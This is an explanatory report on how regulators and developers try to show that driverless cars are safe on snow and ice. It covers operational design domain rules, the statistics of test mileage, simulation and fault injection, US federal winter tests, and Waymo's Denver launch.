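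The manufacturer has to describe the conditions in its ODD, including road conditions, weather and lighting. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), which analyses the January draft of the global text, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements. For example, the draft states that the ADS "shall not cause a collision", but the manufacturer has to choose and defend its own friction values and stopping distances. This suits a field in which a fixed test would soon be out of date, but it also means that two authorities could judge the same evidence about ice differently.

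Under the UN rules, leaving the ODD is one reason for the car to enter a "mitigated risk condition", the rules' term for a minimal risk condition. Important details are still open. A British paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, lists questions about how to assess the risk of such a stop and what the ADS must do afterwards. Another British paper suggests considering new requirements for cars that don't receive expected remote support, as happened to Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut. A third identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching provision for assessing them.

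The EU already has its own binding rules for fully automated vehicles, which are more explicit about the operational design domain (ODD). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) requires the automated driving system to recognise the limits of its ODD, anticipate leaving it, and carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary. The conditions it must be able to recognise include rain, snow and fog.

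The United States leaves far more to manufacturers, who certify their own vehicles. It has no federal safety rule for ADSs specifically, so no federal regulator has to approve a safety case or a winter ODD before a driverless car goes into service. NHTSA can act afterwards if it finds a defect, as the flood recall shows. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), published in January, asked for views on the draft global text, including how it might relate to future domestic action. The agency is also updating its voluntary guidance and may add a chapter on safety cases. Comments on the guidance are open until 31 July 2027, so it will probably not be complete before the winter of 2027–28.

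China's mandatory standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, if the person in a Level 3 car fails to take over, the ADS must perform a minimum risk manoeuvre and be able to change lanes to do so. On ice, the car may have too little grip or visibility to change lanes.

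## What can winter testing and simulation show?

Most regulators leave it to manufacturers to show that their cars are safe on ice. The most direct evidence would come from counting crashes during winter driving, but serious crashes are so rare that this would take an impractical number of miles.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose a developer wants to show that its cars have fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles. If crashes happen independently at a constant rate λ per mile, the chance of driving N miles without one is e^(−λN). For 95 percent confidence, the cars must go so far without a fatal crash that cars with rate λ would have had only a 5 percent chance of managing it:

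e^(−λN) = 0.05, which gives N = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3/λ.

Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car has fewer than one fatal crash per 100 million miles takes about 300 million miles of driving without a fatal crash. If one fatal crash occurs during testing, the requirement rises to about 474 million miles.

Nearly all of those miles could be on dry roads. If 1 percent of driving is on ice, driving 300 million miles on ice takes about 30 billion miles overall, or 300 times the fully autonomous mileage that Waymo had reported by October 2025. The overall rate can also be good when the rate on ice is terrible. Cars with one fatal crash per 2 million miles on ice would have 50 times the limit there, but those crashes would add only one per 200 million miles to the overall rate.

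Driving without a fatal crash is also the best case for the developer. If human drivers have one fatal crash per 100 million miles and the car is 20 percent safer, the developer needs about 14 billion miles on the relevant kind of road to have an 80 percent chance of showing that it is safer at all.

The formula treats every mile as an independent test, but winter miles are not independent. Fifty cars crossing the same city in the same storm cover many miles but are tested in only one storm.

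### Getting more from each winter

Developers can count less severe events, which happen more often than fatal crashes. If one crash in 100 is fatal, a crash rate below one per million miles implies a fatal crash rate below one per 100 million miles, and 3 million miles without a crash are enough to show this. The calculation assumes that the ratio is right for automated cars on ice. If one crash in 20 is fatal there, the same 3 million miles show only that the fatal crash rate is below one per 20 million miles.

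Near misses are more frequent still, but a definition that works on dry roads can fail in winter. Suppose a developer counts a near miss whenever a car brakes harder than 4 m/s². On ice with μ = 0.1, the car can't brake harder than about 1 m/s², so the count stays at zero even if the car slides through a junction.

Targeted sampling means seeking out the dangerous conditions. If half of the test miles are on ice instead of 1 percent, 300 million icy miles take 600 million miles overall instead of 30 billion. The developer then weights the results by how common each surface is in normal service:

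overall rate = 0.99 · (rate off ice) + 0.01 · (rate on ice).

Winter testing works only if the test roads resemble those in the service area. Cold packed snow in northern Michigan may give more grip than melting ice in Denver, and a crew that starts at nine in the morning may miss black ice that was there at six.

Scenario tests save far more driving because they stage the hazard. The safety case for the frozen bridge used an estimate that a taxi meets a stopped vehicle on an icy deck once in 100,000 hours. About 3,000 successful runs on a track would support a claim that the probability of failure in such an encounter is below one in 1,000. At five minutes each, the runs take 250 hours, whereas meeting 3,000 such vehicles in ordinary service would take 300 million hours. But the developer has to assume that the estimated encounter rate is right and that the runs resemble real encounters.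 If the crew prepares the same patch of ice every morning, the 3,000 runs may test little more than one case.

### Roads, tracks, chambers and software

| Method | What is real | What the tester controls | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public roads | Car, weather, road and traffic | Where and when to drive | Dangerous combinations are rare and nobody can repeat them exactly |
| Closed track | Car, tyres and surface | Speed, obstacles and, partly, the surface | Few runs, little traffic, and ice that changes during the day |
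| Snow chamber | Sensors, heaters and cold | Temperature and snowfall | Little room to drive, and artificial snow may stick differently |
| Simulation | The driving software | Everything | Results depend on the sensor and tyre models |
| Fault injection | The software, and often recorded sensor data | Type, severity and timing of each fault | It covers only the faults that someone has programmed |

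Developers can combine these methods. For example, they can coat a lidar with ice in a chamber, measure how much range it loses, and apply that loss in thousands of simulated bridge crossings. They can then repeat the worst few crossings on a track.

### How simulators model snow and ice

A simulator can calculate the effect of falling snow on a lidar beam by beam:

1. Choose a snowfall rate, and scatter flakes of realistic sizes at random in the air.
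2. For each beam, find the flakes in its path and calculate how much light each one blocks and reflects.
3. Calculate the echoes from the flakes and from whatever stands behind them.
4. Add noise, discard echoes too weak to detect, and report the rest as the real sensor would.

A snowflake covers a smaller share of a wider beam. A 5 mm flake covers a quarter of a 1 cm beam but only 6 percent of one that has spread to 2 cm. For cameras, the simulator either draws the whole scene or adds snow and fog to a real photograph.

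Ice requires a tyre model. A simplified version of the "Magic Formula", a widely used one, gives the friction u that a tyre uses at wheel slip s:

u = D · sin(C · arctan(B · s)).

Here D is the peak of the curve and equals μ, C sets the curve's shape, and the product BCD is its slope at small slip. The simplest way to simulate ice is to lower only D, say from 0.8 to 0.1. But this also divides the initial slope by eight, whereas on real roads the curves for asphalt and ice start with similar slopes.

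This can badly distort a test of ice detection. With C = 1.6 and B = 31, braking gently at 0.5 m/s² produces a slip of 0.13 percent on asphalt. If only D changes, the slip on ice is 1.1 percent, which is easy to detect. If B also rises eightfold to keep the initial slope, the slip is 0.14 percent, almost the same as on asphalt. A detector based on wheel slip could therefore perform very well in a simulation that changes only D, but fail on a real icy bridge.

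Running a simulation more times does not correct errors in its model. If a simulator always uses a friction coefficient of 0.1, the taxi in the safety case can enter the icy deck at 37 km/h a million times without a collision. On a real deck with a coefficient of 0.09, it would hit a van at the edge of the taxi's sensor range every time.

### Checking a simulator against real weather

Engineers can check the parts of a simulator separately. For the lidar model, they record a known target in measured snowfall and compare the number of echoes from the target and the distances of the false points with the model's output. For the tyre model, they brake a real car on ice. A stop from 30 km/h in 35 m implies a friction coefficient of about 0.10, and a model with constant friction predicts 140 m from 60 km/h. If the real car needs 160 m, the model omits some effect, such as ice melting slightly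 under sliding tyres. These comparisons are most useful in conditions the engineers did not use to tune the models.

Testers also need to check whether the driving software makes the same mistakes in simulated and real conditions, because images that look realistic to people can still affect a network differently from real ones. For example, the best detector that Keser and colleagues tested recognised artificial rain almost perfectly but missed about a third of real rainy scenes. Its results for dense artificial fog and real fog were much closer, so a good match in one kind of weather is weak evidence about another.

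A simulator can even get the direction of an effect wrong. If it adds snowflakes to the air but leaves the parked cars clean, it would probably predict that lidar detection of cars gets worse as more snow falls, whereas Yang and Bos found in real scans that it improved.

Nobody appears to have published a comparison of how a complete driverless system performs on real and simulated ice. The Minnesota Department of Transportation's *Evaluating Weather's Effects on the Accuracy of Automated Vehicles* (2022) reports on both simulations and road tests of lidar in winter, but a lidar study can't show whether a simulated car brakes like a real one.

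### Breaking the sensors on purpose

Fault injection tests how the software handles faulty sensor data. The toolkit that Possenti and colleagues released with their list of sensor faults has 94 routines (41 for cameras, 27 for lidar and 26 for radar), each with four levels of severity. A tester can apply a fault to consecutive frames, and the toolkit labels each frame with the fault's category, its severity and the affected part of the sensor. The tester can then compare a health monitor's output with these labels to measure how late the monitor raised the alarm.

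For the frozen bridge, a tester could block part of the lidar's view starting 120 m before the deck, then repeat the run with the blockage starting at 80 m and 40 m. The 94 routines at four levels give 376 single faults but almost 70,000 pairs, so here too testers have to start with faults that share a cause.

The routines imitate symptoms, and Possenti and colleagues illustrate them on recordings from Boreas but don't measure how closely the altered data match the output of real broken or frozen sensors. A recording also can't respond to the software's decisions, so if the software brakes, the next frame still comes from a car that kept going. Testing the whole response requires a simulator, and Possenti and colleagues describe several earlier tools that use one. AVFI, for example, injects faults into sensor inputs, neural networks and computer hardware in CARLA. DriveFI searches for the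 faults that reduce safety the most, which is more efficient than picking faults at random.

### The US federal winter tests

In January 2016, Ford announced what it called the industry's first automated driving tests on snow-covered roads (CollisionWeek, *Ford Conducts First Snow Tests of Autonomous Vehicles*, 2016). The most detailed public results from that early period come from tests that the US Federal Highway Administration funded at a proving ground in East Liberty, Ohio. Those results are now out of date because the cars' hardware and software are at least five years old.

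For *Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather* (2019), Neumeister and Pape tested three production cars in March 2018 and two others in January 2019. All five had Level 2 driver assistance and at least one camera, and four also had radar. A professional driver sat behind the wheel and took over when necessary. To ice the sensors, the team left cars in a cold chamber overnight and tested them first thing in the morning.

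None of the cars tested could keep its lane with any ice over the cameras. Ice over the radar generally stopped the cars from following the vehicle ahead, though one car with a clear windscreen camera could still do so at low speed. Light falling snow caused no trouble, but modest amounts of slush on parts of a heated radar impaired adaptive cruise control. When the sun was low on a curve, the cars in the second round prompted the driver to take over about half the time.

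The cars also kept their lane better on fully snow-covered roads than on roads with patchy snow. One car needed to see both lane lines, while another could follow a single line or any edge with enough contrast. A car that follows edges might mistake the edge of a snow patch for a lane line, which would explain the result.

*Automated Vehicles and Adverse Weather Phase 3* (Boyapati, Eddy and Seitz) reports a later round of winter tests with two vehicles. One was a production car with Level 2 driver assistance, eight cameras and a forward radar. The other was a Level 3 prototype with lidar, two cameras and three radars, which followed a programmed path on a detailed map. The tests took place at −18 to 0 °C, with about 8 to 15 cm of snow. Each vehicle made seven runs per condition, and the table shows how many succeeded.

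| Task | Level 2 car | Level 3 prototype |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the lane on a dry road | 7 | 7 |
| Keep the lane in a ploughed lane | 7 | 7 |
| Keep the lane on ice | 7 | 7 |
| Keep the lane in tyre ruts through snow | 0 | 6 |
| Change lanes between ruts | 0 | 6 |
| Change from a clear lane into ruts | 0 | 7 |
| Cross a junction with patchy slush | 0 | 6 |
| Stop for a dummy car on ice | 7 | Not tested |

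(At the junction, the Level 2 car drove straight ahead and the prototype turned left.)

Boyapati and colleagues attribute the difference to lidar and the map. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Equip Automated Vehicles with Redundant Driving Automation System Components for Enhanced Safety* (2024) advises developers to consider lidar-based perception over cameras for winter. But Boyapati and colleagues' comparison can't separate the effect of lidar from that of the map. The map gave the prototype the lane's position, so it did not have to find markings under the snow. Its dependence on the map also caused its failures. In one run, it lost track of its position and calculated that it was more than 24 m off its path when it was about 1.5 m off.

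Some of the Level 2 car's failures were also safer than others. In the ruts, its steering assistance did not switch on because it couldn't detect the lane markings, which is reasonable for a system that relies on them. When the car changed from a clear lane into ruts, the assistance stayed on and the car straddled two lanes in all seven runs.

Seven runs can expose a serious weakness, but they are far too few to show that a car is reliable. If a car succeeds in all n runs, its failure probability could still be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95 percent confidence, which is 35 percent for seven runs.

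The successes on ice are weaker evidence than they seem. Boyapati and colleagues were testing perception, and they state that slippery surfaces were not a test condition. Only the stopping test challenged the tyres' grip. The car approached the dummy at 40 km/h and took an average of 15.6 seconds to stop on ice, compared with 11.7 on a dry road. These times imply average decelerations of about 0.7 and 1.0 m/s², so both were gentle stops with plenty of warning. Boyapati and colleagues think the car chose a safer deceleration on ice, but its anti-lock brakes were working during these stops, so it may have had less grip. None of the tests included an obstacle that the car detected late, which is the problem on the bridge.

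### Waymo's winter testing

The public evidence on Waymo comes mainly from the company's own statements. By October 2025, Waymo had driven tens of thousands of miles in snowy conditions in Upstate New York, Michigan's Upper Peninsula and the Sierra Nevada. It had also made its cars lose traction on icy closed courses, tested them in a snow chamber, and simulated rare events such as the heavy snowfall in New Orleans in early 2025. In November 2025, it began driving in Minneapolis with two types of vehicle (Waymo, 2025).

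Waymo's tests include all the main kinds except deliberate fault injection, which the company doesn't mention. But Waymo has not said how many track runs it made, how slippery the surfaces were, how often the cars failed, or how it checked its simulator. It also hasn't said how many of the snowy miles had a person in the driver's seat. Even 50,000 snowy miles without a crash of any kind would support only the claim that the crash rate is below about one per 17,000 miles.

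Miles driven with a safety driver help developers find problems, but they can't be counted as driverless miles. A careful safety driver takes over before the car slides, so the test doesn't show whether the software would have recovered. Developers can simulate what would have happened next, but on ice the result depends on the tyre model.

### From a mild winter to a driverless service in Denver

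Waymo expected to gain some of its winter experience in Denver. It began there in September 2025 with about a dozen cars and people behind the wheel, according to CBS News Colorado's *Driverless Waymo cars coming to Denver*. Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025) reports that the cars were still mapping streets in early December, and that Waymo had not set a date for testing the automated mode with a driver on board. People therefore probably drove at least some of the Denver winter miles.

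Denver then had its hottest and driest winter in nearly a century. Waymo spokesperson Sandy Karp argued in Westword's *Will Denver's Snowless Winter Affect Waymo's Rollout?* that this didn't matter much, because what one car learns benefits the whole fleet, "whether that vehicle is driving through routine snowstorms in Minneapolis" or in freezing temperatures in Florida. In March 2026, the company released videos of its cars on snow in Denver and five other cities.

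Karp's argument is sound for recognising snow, since snow on a lidar window has much the same effect in Minneapolis as in Denver. It is weaker for local hazards, such as which bridges freeze first or which streets the city leaves unploughed. Karp acknowledged that Waymo was still working on practical problems, including picking up passengers around snowbanks and fitting its service around road maintenance. Videos chosen by the company also can't show how often its cars fail.

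Waymo's final driverless tests before its Denver launch took place in summer. On 8 July, the company was still weeks away from fully autonomous rides there (Metzger, 2026, *No-mo drivers*). By 21 August, its new Ojai vans had been carrying employees for more than a month and often drove empty (Chuang, 2026, *Waymo cars will land in Denver "soon"*). The public service opened on 1 September, with dozens of vans covering 60 square miles (155 km²) and extra sensor cleaning for snow (Prentzel, 2026, *Waymo will offer public rides in Denver starting Tuesday*).

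Denver averages about 56 inches (142 cm) of snow a year, compared with less than 5 inches in Nashville, previously Waymo's coldest city, according to TNW's *Waymo opens driverless rides in Denver, San Diego and Tampa*. Waymo did not say whether the vans would drive in snow. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public account of how the driverless service has performed on snow or ice.

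| Waymo's driving | In the driver's seat | Public information about snow |
|---|---|---|
| Snowy miles up to October 2025 | Not stated | "Tens of thousands" of miles |
| Fully autonomous miles up to October 2025 | Nobody | Over 100 million miles, not divided by weather |
| Denver, winter 2025–26 | Waymo staff | Videos, but no mileage |
| Denver, July and August 2026 | Often nobody | None, because it was summer |
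| Denver public service, since September 2026 | Nobody | No mileage or crash rate |

Waymo has published data showing that its cars have fewer injury crashes at junctions than human drivers do, as Denver7's *Despite not-so-snowy winter, Waymo still steering toward 2026 Denver rollout* notes. Most of that driving was in places with little snow, so the comparison can't be applied to icy roads. No operator appears to have published separate crash rates for dry roads, snow and ice.

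The first full winter in Denver could provide some of this evidence. If 50 vans each drove 100 miles a day on 20 snowy days, they would cover 100,000 miles. If none of them crashed, that would support a crash rate below about one per 33,000 miles, which is enough to rule out frequent minor crashes but not rare fatal ones. But if Waymo pauses the service whenever it snows, a winter without crashes won't show how safely the vans drive in snow.

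### Other operators and other countries

Detroit may allow a comparison between different sensors. Tesla's camera-only robotaxis and Waymo's cars were both on its streets by November 2026, according to WJR's *Can Robotaxis Handle Michigan Winters?* (2026). Their winter performance there is still unknown. It is also unclear from sightings how many of the cars operate without a person in the driver's seat, and mixing supervised and driverless miles would make the comparison misleading.

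Outside the United States, most public evidence on winter driving comes from research rather than robotaxi services. The Canadian lidar scans and Finnish road images discussed earlier are useful for testing perception and friction estimates, but researchers ran their software on recordings, so they can't be used to calculate a crash rate for driverless cars.

TNW reports that Europe's first commercial robotaxi service has opened in Zagreb, where winters can bring snow and ice, but its report includes no winter results. Waymo planned to start mapping Munich in autumn 2026 and hopes to open a service there in late 2027. EU approval covers the weather in which a system may drive, so Waymo will have to tell the authorities whether its Munich service will operate in snow. It did not give the public that information in Denver.
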